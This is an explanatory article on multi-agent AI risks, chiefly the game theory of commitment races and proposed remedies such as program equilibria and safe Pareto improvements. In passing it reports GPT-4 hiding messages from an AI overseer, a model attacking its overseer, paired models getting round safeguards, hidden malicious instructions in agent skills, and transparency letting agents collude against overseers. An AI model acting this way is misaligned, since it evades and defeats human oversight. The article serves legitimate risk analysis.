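# Multi-agent AI risks supported mainly by theory: commitment races, emergent collective agency and selection pressure

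## Which multi-agent AI risks rest on theory, and what does that mean?

Multi-agent AI risks are risks of harm from the way several AI systems interact, rather than from a fault in any one of them. Some of these harms have already occurred in a simple form. For example, automated trading programs helped deepen a stock-market crash in 2010. Other risks are supported mainly by arguments that researchers have derived from mathematical models or adapted from biology, war and markets. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether AI agents behave as these arguments predict.

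### Agents, principals and games

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through its own sequence of actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the most common current design. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, runs inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools such as a web browser, observe the result and repeat. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers once and stops. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

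*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example of agents interfering with each other. An automated assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Suppose two diners, Ana and Ben, each have such an assistant. Using made-up scores for their evenings, both diners get 3 if each assistant books one table. If only Ana's assistant books everywhere, she gets 4 because she can choose freely, and Ben gets 1 because few tables are left. If both assistants book everywhere, the restaurants respond with deposits and waiting lists, and each diner gets 2.

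Ana scores higher if her assistant books everywhere, whatever Ben's does. She gets 4 instead of 3 if Ben's assistant holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if it overbooks. The same holds for Ben. Double overbooking is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing only its own strategy, even though both diners would prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game, because the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both assistants have worked correctly and served their principals faithfully. Hammond and colleagues conclude that making every agent loyal to its own principal is not enough to prevent conflict between agents.

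Some games have several equilibria. Driving on either side of the road works if everyone picks the same side, but is dangerous if they don't. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles (pull to the right) and another on Indian rules (pull to the left). The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

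### A taxonomy with uneven support

The Cooperative AI Foundation published a 44-author review by Hammond and colleagues in February 2025. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) calls it perhaps the most comprehensive review of risks in multi-agent AI. The review distinguishes three ways for a group of agents to fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for some of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. The review also identifies seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can lead to these failures.

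| Risk factor | How harm can arise | Case studies in its own section |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents hold facts that others lack, and may hide or distort them | A trading agent that learned to manipulate a market benchmark |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their links alter a whole network | News articles that lost accuracy as AI rewrote them; malicious instructions that spread between agents |
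| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour undesirable traits | Language models whose strategies passed down through generations |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops | The 2010 stock-market crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot bind themselves to a bargain, or bind themselves to a threat | The Soviet Perimeter system |
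| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that its members lack | None |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents make new attacks possible and offer new targets | Two models that together got round safeguards; a model that attacked its AI overseer |

Hammond and colleagues wanted to support each risk with something firmer than speculation, but their evidence is very uneven. Of their 13 case studies, three are historical, seven come from earlier research, and three are experiments they ran themselves because they found nothing else to cite. The evidence for collusion comes from a real market, German petrol retailing, where profit margins rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The evidence for commitment is a Cold War system for guaranteeing nuclear retaliation, which is evidence about automated threats but not about AI agents that choose their own. The evidence for selection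 is one small simulation, in which Vallinder and Hughes let language models inherit the strategies of successful predecessors.

The authors had nothing comparable for emergent agency. In footnote 49, they explain that they knew of simple robots, modelled on termites, that build large structures without central direction. But they knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those running on language models, and of none anywhere that posed an obvious risk.

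Hammond and colleagues' summary table fits poorly with their footnote, since it lists two case studies under emergent agency. One is the petrol market, where the algorithms were far simpler than the agents the footnote describes. The other is an experiment by Jones and colleagues, who paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that does not. The pair produced vulnerable computer code in 43% of attempts, while each model alone did so in less than 3%. But Hammond and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of mere accumulation, in which abilities add up without anything new emerging. The footnote is therefore a better guide than the table to what evidence they thought they had.

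In early 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the announcement published with the taxonomy, stated that most of the dynamics in the taxonomy had "not yet emerged". Researchers have since looked for collective agency in populations of language models, and Reid and colleagues cite several such studies. Evidence from systems in use has grown more slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, still found such evidence "limited" for multi-agent failures in general.

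### Five kinds of support

The risks differ in the number and kind of case studies behind them. Their support can be divided into five kinds: derivation, analogy, simulation, laboratory results and field observation.

A derivation, such as the restaurant example, deduces a conclusion from stated assumptions. Given those scores and assistants that always pick what is best for their own users, overbooking necessarily follows. But the assumptions may not fit a real assistant. Its maker may have capped the number of bookings, or the tactic may never come up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, argues more generally that an idealised incentive does not show that a learned system will act on it, much less succeed. Showing that requires evidence about the particular system, including its capabilities, its opportunities and the safeguards around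 it.

An argument by analogy applies a conclusion from an observed case to an unobserved one. Hammond and colleagues use termites to explain how a group of AI agents might come to have a goal, though they admit that the discussion is "necessarily quite speculative". A single termite cannot build a mound, and nobody would say it aims to, but ascribing that aim to the colony predicts the colony's behaviour very well. The analogy is limited because the causes at work in the two cases match only partly. AI agents share information and copy themselves more easily than insects do, which favours the argument. But evolution has shaped termite colonies over millions of years, and most groups of AI agents have no such history.

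In a simulation, researchers program the process they want to study and observe the results. This can reveal consequences too complex to deduce, but the results depend on the assumptions built into the program. Vallinder and Hughes, for example, observed the behavior of real language models but designed the inheritance rule themselves. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a proposal for studying the safety of AI populations, warns that language models may make simulations harder to validate because the models' inner workings are opaque and their outputs vary by chance. Hammond and colleagues also note that simulating a large population of the most advanced agents would be too expensive, so researchers have to use smaller models, which may not behave the same way.

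Laboratory results come from measuring what actual AI systems do under controlled conditions. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models share a fishery, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs. The lake was imaginary, but the models overfished by their own decisions, without any rule of the experiment making them do so. Many studies of language models are both laboratory experiments and simulations, so the two categories overlap. It remains uncertain whether laboratory results hold elsewhere, because agents outside the laboratory face different stakes, rules and counterparts.

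Field observation removes that doubt but leaves the cause uncertain. Petrol margins can rise for many reasons, so investigators have to work out what the algorithms contributed. Field evidence also tends to arrive only after the harm has begun.

### Existence claims and prevalence claims

How well theory supports a claim depends on the kind of claim. A sound derivation can establish that something can happen under stated conditions (an existence claim), provided that real systems can meet its assumptions. Claims about how often, how soon or how severely it will happen (prevalence claims) need observation, because a derivation cannot show how often real systems meet those assumptions.

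Experimental evidence is similarly lopsided. Reid and colleagues point out that one example is enough to show that an agent has a capability, while showing that it lacks one would take exhaustive testing of an agent that may be hiding it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) quantifies this problem for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. If one system fails once in 1,000 trials and another once in 2,000, a clean run of 520 trials is only about 1.3 times as probable for the safer system, so it hardly distinguishes them. A single failure in 520 trials is also weak evidence about the rate, since it is about 1.5 times as probable for the worse system. But if testers can reproduce that failure, they have settled whether the system is capable of it, which no number of clean runs could do.

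Evidence that a behaviour can occur does not show that it is likely. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes this criticism of research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend. A striking episode may reflect a stable tendency or a chance response to odd circumstances, and researchers cannot know the extent of the risk until they measure how likely the behaviour is and whether it replicates.

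Researchers often rely on expert judgement where measurements are missing. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks, including multi-agent risks. On average, the experts gave each risk a more than 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical countermeasures in place. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues state that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated real-world frequencies. This caveat is important for multi-agent risks because the experts were judging largely from the same arguments and the same few experiments as everyone else, so their estimate is not independent evidence.

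### Three risks that rest mainly on theory

Three of the risks in the taxonomy depend mostly on derivation and analogy.

The first risk is the commitment race. An agent makes a credible commitment when it binds itself to future conduct and others believe it will follow through. In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. The agents may then make incompatible commitments, and trying to keep them harms everyone.

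Emergent collective agency is goal-directed behaviour that can be attributed to a group but not to any member alone. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes the danger as several simpler AI systems inadvertently forming a "super-agent" with goals and capabilities distinct from those of any individual system.

Selection pressure is any process that causes agents with some traits to be copied or used more than others. Its effects build up when there is heredity, meaning that copies or successors tend to resemble their source. If deceptive or grasping agents attract more users or leave more successors, their traits could spread through a population even if no developer wanted them.

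Collusion and cascading failures may well do more damage in the near term, and they have much more empirical support. Besides the German petrol study, Hammond and colleagues cite a documented case of algorithmic collusion on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands. They also describe a laboratory test in which GPT-4 slipped hidden messages past an AI overseer 26% of the time. The evidence for cascades includes the 2010 crash, which wiped about $1 trillion off the US stock market in 15 minutes. When Hammond and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite news articles, the share of factual questions it could still answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Reid and colleagues report confirmed real-world incidents of malicious instructions hidden in the add-on "skills" that agents download. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent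 Systems* (2026) adds experiments on agents that compete for shared resources, hand work down a chain or decide as a group. Researchers mostly argue about the scale of collusion and cascades and how to remedy them, but they still argue about whether commitment races, emergent collective agency and selection pressure would operate among AI agents at all outside a setting built to produce them.

These three risks rest mainly on theory partly because the conditions for observing them have been rare. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues noted that agents able to bind themselves were not yet widespread, and that experiments with many copies of an advanced model were very expensive. Selection can be observed only over successive generations of agents. Pricing algorithms, by contrast, have had years to collude in real markets. The lack of field cases is therefore less reassuring for commitment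 races, collective agency and selection than it would have been for collusion.

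## What is a commitment race, and does the argument for it hold?

A bargainer that has visibly given up the ability to back down can force the other side to back down. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applied this old observation to AI agents that can bind themselves by rewriting their own code. If such agents all see the advantage of binding themselves first, they may do so too early and make incompatible commitments. The argument holds in simple games, and economists had found the same failure in models of human bargaining decades earlier. It is less clear whether real agents would meet its assumptions, especially that commitments are final and that the agents have no shared idea of a fair deal.

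### The argument step by step

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents he calls consequentialists, in a narrower sense than usual. Such an agent judges its current options only by their expected consequences, ignoring how those options came about. If a blackmailer has made paying the least bad option, the agent pays. It takes the blackmailer's responsibility for the situation into account only if paying would invite more blackmail.

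Kokotajlo describes these agents as both "cowards" and "bullies". They yield to credible threats because, once a threat is in place, yielding has better consequences than resisting. They also threaten others whenever they expect them to yield and not retaliate.

Suppose two such agents, A and B, have to divide something. If A learns that B has already bound itself to a demand, A treats that demand as fixed and chooses its best remaining option. B therefore gains by committing before A does, and A gains by committing before it learns of B's demand. Each has a reason to commit early, when it knows least about the other agent and about the consequences of its own commitment. If both commit without knowing the other's demand, they can lock in an outcome disastrous for both.

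Kokotajlo explains that whether a commitment is "early" depends on what the agent has learned about the others by the time it chooses, not on clock time. If A commits on Monday and B, having heard nothing, commits on Tuesday, A gains no advantage from the extra day. But if B studies A's code on Sunday and works out what A will commit to on Monday, B will give way to a commitment A has not yet made.

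Thinking can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage in the race. If it reasons carefully about a rival, it may learn what the rival will demand, and an agent of this kind gives in to demands it knows about. This puts it under pressure to commit before thinking the matter through.

Kokotajlo described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held" and did not predict that disastrous commitments would happen by default. He argued that the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

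### A game of Chicken with commitments

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose each gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets 0. These are the scores from the restaurant example, except that mutual aggression now gives 0 instead of 2. If one driver keeps going, the other therefore does best to swerve and get 1 instead of 0.

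The game has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. It also has a symmetric equilibrium, in which both choose at random. If the opponent goes straight with probability p, going straight yields 4(1 − p) on average and swerving yields 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p. These averages are equal when p is 1/2. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver therefore goes straight half the time, they crash in 25% of games, and each scores 2 on average.

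Now suppose that before the game, each driver either commits irrevocably to going straight or waits. They choose without seeing each other's choice, and any commitments then become visible. A driver who waited swerves if the other has committed. If both waited, they play the symmetric equilibrium, which is worth 2 to each.

| | B commits | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 1 |
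| **A waits** | A gets 1, B gets 4 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If the opponent commits with probability q, committing yields 4(1 − q) and waiting yields q + 2(1 − q), which simplifies to 2 − q. These are equal when q is 2/3, so in the symmetric equilibrium each driver commits two-thirds of the time. Both commit in 4/9 of games and crash. Both wait in 1/9 of games and crash in a quarter of those, which adds 1/36. The total crash rate is 17/36, or 47%, and each driver's average score falls to 4/3.

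The option to commit nearly doubles the crash rate and cuts both scores by a third. Both drivers would be better off if neither had the option, but neither gains by giving it up alone. It would help only partly if two waiting drivers could always agree to swerve and so get 3 each. Each driver would still commit half the time, and they would crash in 25% of games.

The game also has asymmetric equilibria without crashes, in which one driver always commits and the other always waits, with unequal payoffs of 4 and 1. Drivers could reach one of these if a convention or a visible difference between them settled who gives way. The 47% figure therefore applies only to drivers who have no such way to tell their roles apart.

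### Two fair demands that clash

Agents can also end up in conflict without trying to exploit anyone. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to resist and punish bullying, but they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand for more than the demander would get under the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They go to war when they meet many years later.

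Nash's solution is one standard definition of a fair bargain. It is the division that makes the product of the two agents' gains as large as possible. Suppose two agents divide ten units, each worth one point to whoever gets it. The second agent can use at most six, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. Nash's solution gives each agent five units. The limit of six makes no difference, because the product would be largest at five each even without it.

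The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in proportion to the most each agent could get, here 10 and 6. The result is (6.25, 3.75), so the second agent now gets less because of its limited capacity.

If the first agent commits to 6.25 units and the second to 5, they claim 11.25 units when only ten are available, even though each asks only for its share under a respectable theory of fairness. If each held the other's theory, they would claim 5 and 3.75, leaving 1.25 units over. So different ideas of fairness do not always produce conflict. The danger is greatest when each agent adopts the standard that suits it best, which it also has the most reason to do.

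### Earlier models of the same failure

The economist Thomas Schelling described the problem in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), long before anyone applied it to AI. He imagined a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

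Schelling then imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer binding, so whoever makes the first firm offer wins. But if the two sides bargain by letter, and the pledge binds as soon as it is signed, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and the sale fails although both wanted it. Schelling noticed that a party known to be out of reach of messages may have the advantage, because no letter can deter it from committing. He also noted that each side has a reason to hold back, because the other may already have signed.

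Vincent Crawford built a formal model of this idea in 1982. Each bargainer announces a demand and then privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. Dutta explains that this uncertainty can lead both sides to attempt aggressive commitments, which can end in an impasse. In *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, Dutta changed the assumptions so that each side learns what both would lose before deciding whether to stand firm, and disagreement can then disappear.

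In a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, conflict is harder to avoid. Both bargainers can try to make an irrevocable commitment at a small cost, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If attempts never fail, there are three possible outcomes: one side takes everything, the other side does, or conflict is highly likely. If attempts can fail, only one outcome remains, and it ends in conflict with probability q².

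A simplified version shows why unreliable commitments make matters worse. Suppose each attempt to commit succeeds independently with probability q. A committed bargainer takes the whole pie from an uncommitted one, two uncommitted bargainers split it equally, and two committed ones get nothing. Against an opponent who attempts to commit, a bargainer gets (1 − q²)/2 of the pie on average by also attempting and (1 − q)/2 by waiting. Attempting therefore gains q(1 − q)/2. It gains even more against an opponent who waits, so both bargainers attempt to commit if the cost is below q(1 − q)/2. If commitments hold 90% of the time, that threshold is 4.5% of the pie. The bargainers then end up in conflict 81% of the time, and each expects less than 10% of the pie, compared with 50% if neither had tried.

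When commitments never fail, the difference is zero, so even a tiny disadvantage is enough to make one side stand aside. But each side has a reason to be ready if the other's commitment might fail.

This result depends on the side that gives way getting nothing. In the game of Chicken above, a driver who swerves still gets 1. The same calculation then shows that waiting is the better reply to an opponent who tries to commit, if commitments hold more than two-thirds of the time. The peaceful outcomes can therefore survive when commitments are reliable and demands are moderate.

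Reliability also matters in larger groups. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* analyses groups in which members can declare that they will reject any offer below a certain level. If agreement must be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains, and efficient equilibria exist only if commitments are reliable enough and the group is small enough. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can make a deal without a stubborn member. Commitment races among many AI agents would therefore be more dangerous where each agent has a veto.

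Other models produce milder failures or none. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random. The bargainers start with incompatible demands and reach agreement once one commitment lapses, so the only damage is delay. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. As the penalty for backing down grows very large, their agreement approaches the Kalai solution, another standard of fairness.

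Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, review this literature and point to a more general result. If commitments are free, permanent and certain to hold, they may add bad outcomes, but every equilibrium of the original bargaining game, including the good ones, is still available.

Chlaß and Miettinen also tested commitments on people, who divided €12 in pairs. One person proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. Responders who could commit in advance demanded roughly half, although in theory they should demand €10. When both sides could commit at the same time, both chose demands close to an even split, and in late rounds they wasted almost no money. These pairs did better than pairs who could not commit at all.

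This is encouraging, but the participants had two big advantages over Kokotajlo's two AI systems. They were dividing cash, where an even split is an obvious standard, and they could learn over many rounds. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues that supports only part of Kokotajlo's argument. Proposers conceded more to credible commitments, as the argument assumes. But responders committed in much the same way whether or not they knew what the proposer had committed to.

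### Would capable agents see the trap?

One objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that agents would weigh the benefits of further thought, but the race would still push them to commit sooner than is good for them, possibly before they are very wise. Each agent would benefit from committing before the rest, even though all of them would be better off if everyone waited and learned more.

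In the Chicken example, foresight alone does not prevent crashes. The drivers in the symmetric equilibrium understand the game perfectly and know they will crash 47% of the time, but neither can improve its average score by changing only its own behavior. DiGiovanni makes the point more generally in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). After a conflict, both sides can always see a deal that would have been better for both, but that does not mean either chose badly given what it knew beforehand.

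Foresight might still help agents agree on a better rule. A popular proposal is to make fair demands and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units and one considers 5 each fair. If its opponent demands 6, the agent accepts with a probability just below 5/6. The opponent then expects slightly less than 5, so it has no incentive to demand more, and the agent never has to start a conflict to deter it.

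DiGiovanni objects that this works fully only if nearly all agents adopt the same rule, or if opponents adjust their demands in response to it. An agent in a commitment race may refuse to adjust for the same reason the fair agent does, which is to avoid being exploited. The rule also doesn't remove disagreements about what is fair. In the earlier example, an agent that considers Nash's solution fair would reject the Kalai–Smorodinsky demand of 6.25 slightly more than 20% of the time. That is much better than certain war, but still a high failure rate if the stakes are catastrophic.

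In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) disputed that agents have to rush to commit. It argued that an agent only has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, so it could avoid looking, think for as long as it liked and then commit to a moderate demand. It could also choose mild penalties in case the two demands added up to slightly more than the whole. In the post's example, two agents each claim 51% of a pie, punish each other in small steps and end up with 47% each.

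Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. A careful agent might do well to make an exception for opponents that committed without knowing about the exception, because yielding to them would avoid a fight and could not have encouraged them to commit. But if careful agents do this, agents that commit blindly win, and the race begins again. The author also came to doubt that an agent could easily avoid imagining what its opponent would do. The mild penalties may still prevent a small overlap from escalating, but that is a more modest claim than the title's.

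### Does reputation deter bullying?

People seldom make devastating threats, partly because giving in to one bully attracts others. Kokotajlo accepts that concern for reputation is usually enough to deter threats when stakes are low. Even a purely consequentialist child would not hand over lunch money if that meant losing it every day. But he argues that this protection might be weaker among advanced AI systems. They could commit themselves to a threat by altering their code, and might be able to prove the commitment more easily than people can. Some might be hard to retaliate against. Others might not expect to meet many powerful agents again, so a reputation for firmness would be worth little to them.

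Reputation can also make a commitment race worse. Schelling described it as a powerful means of commitment, and sometimes the only one. A union that negotiates with many employers can credibly refuse to compromise with one of them, because the others would hear about any compromise. Concern for reputation can therefore stop an aggressor from withdrawing a threat, just as it makes a victim resist one.

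The weaker part of Kokotajlo's reply is the claim that AI commitments will be easy to make and prove. A change to an agent's code binds the agent only if nobody can reverse the change, and it influences an opponent only if the opponent can verify it. Schelling noted that the house buyer's bet has a similar weakness, because the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. An AI agent's principal is in the third party's position and may be able to overrule the agent.

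But a principal can also make the commitment. In Schelling's account, an agent whose instructions are visible and hard to change has a bargaining advantage because it lacks the authority to concede. Chlaß and Miettinen cite a 2001 experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which people did better in bargaining by sending delegates whose incentives the other side could see. Someone who gives an AI agent fixed, visible instructions for a negotiation would be using the same tactic, and the agent would not have to modify itself.

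### Would an updateless agent race?

The most technical objection comes from decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy it judged best before learning anything, and later information can affect its actions only as that policy allows. If the policy is to refuse to give in to threats, the agent will refuse when threatened, even if giving in would then have better consequences. It therefore seems to have no need to rush into commitments or avoid learning about its rivals.

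Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to develop this family of decision theories, defends this view in the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a 2024 post by Soto. He argues that an updateless agent should never have to remain ignorant of anything, since it reacts to each piece of information just as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees that such an agent can learn freely, but the difficulty is deciding in advance which of its actions should depend on what it learns. Adapting to an opponent avoids crashes but lets the opponent exploit the agent, and refusing to adapt prevents this exploitation at the risk of a crash. The better choice depends on the agent's initial beliefs about others, which may differ between agents.

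DiGiovanni reaches the same conclusion. If two updateless agents both refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. With the scores above, an agent should go straight if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to swerve. If both agents put that probability at 60%, each expects 2.4 from going straight and 2.2 from swerving, so both go straight. They crash because their initial beliefs were wrong, even though each followed the policy that looked best given those beliefs.

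DiGiovanni grants that updatelessness could prevent cruder mistakes, such as making a clashing demand only because the agent had never considered another standard of fairness. The agent could correct this later, as its earlier self would have wished. But DiGiovanni thinks it is a lot to assume that the agent can act on such a policy and prove to others that it will. Kokotajlo sees becoming updateless as similar to making many commitments at once, so agents might race to do that too.

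Much more intelligent agents would not necessarily find a solution to commitment races. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to gain an advantage. Soto's reply to Yudkowsky compares this with the board game Go, where improving a program makes it better at beating a human but not at beating a copy of itself. Bargaining may resemble playing against the copy. Cooperation may improve faster than the ability to gain an advantage, but that claim would need a separate argument to support it.

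The critics of updatelessness do not conclude that war is likely. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because more kinds of opponents will accept fair demands than aggressive ones, but he rejects the confidence that they must. The risk of conflict therefore depends largely on what agents believe about one another when they commit, and on whether they have safeguards such as commitments conditional on each other's code, fallback agreements that make conflict less damaging, or rules that delay commitment.

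## Could AI agents avoid incompatible commitments, and has this been tested?

Researchers have proposed three main ways for AI agents to avoid incompatible commitments or reduce the harm they cause. The agents could read each other's code before acting, agree in advance to replace a destructive conflict with a less harmful one, or make commitments that bind only after a delay. Each method works in theory if the agents already share something, such as readable code or a trusted registry, but each also gives them something new to disagree about. In experiments, language models have written programs for such games, used enforced contracts and responded to redirected threats. None of these experiments recreated a commitment race, in which agents choose when to commit.

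### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's code as input and then acts for its player. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the restaurant example, CliqueBot would book one table when it meets a copy of itself and book everywhere otherwise. If both assistants run it, Ana and Ben get 3 each. If Ben switches to a program with different text, Ana's assistant books everywhere and Ben gets at most 2. This makes mutual restraint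 an equilibrium, which it was not before.

CliqueBot is brittle because a single extra space in one program ends the cooperation. DupocBot, which Critch and colleagues described in 2022, checks its opponent's behavior instead of its text. It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't, so no opponent can exploit it. Critch and colleagues proved that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, although this seems circular because each can cooperate only after proving that the other will.

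Programs can also simulate each other, but two programs that each run the other before deciding would never finish. Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually ends.

These methods require each agent to see the other's code and to know that this code will run. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that an agent may be unable to inspect all the code, and that someone may modify it after inspection. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that agents may implement conditional commitments in incompatible ways. Agents built on language models are especially hard to read because their behavior depends on billions of numerical weights.

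Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the restaurant example, and found that more transparency led to more cooperation. But in their experiments, cooperation represents collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. Transparency that helps agents avoid a clash could also help them collude against their overseers.

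Even perfect transparency does not settle which program to submit. Suppose two drivers in the game of Chicken each submit a program that swerves if the other program is an exact copy and goes straight otherwise. If the programs' texts differ at all, both drivers go straight and crash. More tolerant programs would prevent accidental mismatches, but the drivers may want different outcomes. A program that always goes straight and one that always swerves are also in equilibrium, with scores of 4 and 1 respectively.

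Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) note in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that commitments of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, but the players still have to settle on one outcome. In Chicken, each driver can secure 1 by swerving, so the possible payoffs include 4 and 1, 3 and 3, and 1 and 4. A driver that wants 4 still has a reason to submit a stubborn program early and make sure its rival reads it.

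### Replacing a crash with something cheaper

A safe Pareto improvement, an idea Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022, makes a disagreement less destructive without resolving it. The parties agree to change how they will settle a dispute, so that each does at least as well as it would have without the change, however they would have bargained. They don't have to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won.

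If the two drivers in Chicken agree to brake late when both go straight, they still collide, but each scores 1 instead of 0. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight also scores 1. If each driver still goes straight half the time, as in the original equilibrium, the average score rises from 2 to 2.25.

But the agreement also makes going straight risk-free. If the other driver goes straight, a driver gets 1 whether they swerve or go straight. If the other driver swerves, they get 4 by going straight and only 3 by swerving. If both drivers respond by always going straight, each gets 1, which is worse than having no agreement. The improvement is therefore safe only if the drivers bargain as they would have without it.

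Sauerberg and Oesterheld deal with this by rescaling every score in a way that keeps the incentives the same. In their version of Chicken, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never concede out of self-interest, because swerving always gives it more. But conceding produces a higher total than any other outcome, so the drivers can use it to fund side payments. Each driver writes down "dare" or "swerve", and both have committed in advance to carry out the matching row of the table.

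| What the drivers write | Original scores | New scores | How they produce the new scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery: 5/12 chance of a crash, 7/12 chance that both swerve |
| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays it 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays it 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays it 4 |

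Each new score is half the old one plus 2.5, so whichever choice was better before is still better. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver dares one time in six under both sets of scores. The average score rises from 2.67 to 3.83, and actual crashes fall from 2.8% of games to 1.2%.

Without the extra option, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorem on side payments rules out any such improvement for the Chicken game with scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Mutual swerving already gives the highest total, so each driver's score for it has to stay at 3. Any rescaling that keeps 3 fixed and raises the lower scores would reduce the top score of 4, leaving a driver worse off in some cases.

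Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outside investor in such cases. The drivers always carry out the outcome with the highest total score, use side payments to give themselves the scores they would otherwise have had, and give the investor whatever is left. The drivers gain because the investor pays them in advance for the right to this surplus. With the table's original scores and no option to concede, the investor receives 24 points if both drivers write "dare" and nothing otherwise. If the investor expects both to write "dare" in one game out of 36, the right is worth two-thirds of a point.

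Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could make his AI agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. This works only if Alice believes that the agent has the new goal.

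### Would agents agree to the improvement?

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, published its plans for studying these methods. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not think this is overwhelmingly likely.

One obstacle, as in the late-braking example, is that agents may demand more if conflict becomes less damaging, and their counterparts may then refuse to take part. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent could reassure the others by making the same demands as it would if they refused. This may not be enough, because an agent might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the counterpart would refuse. Researchers have not settled which of these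 two tests an agent has to pass.

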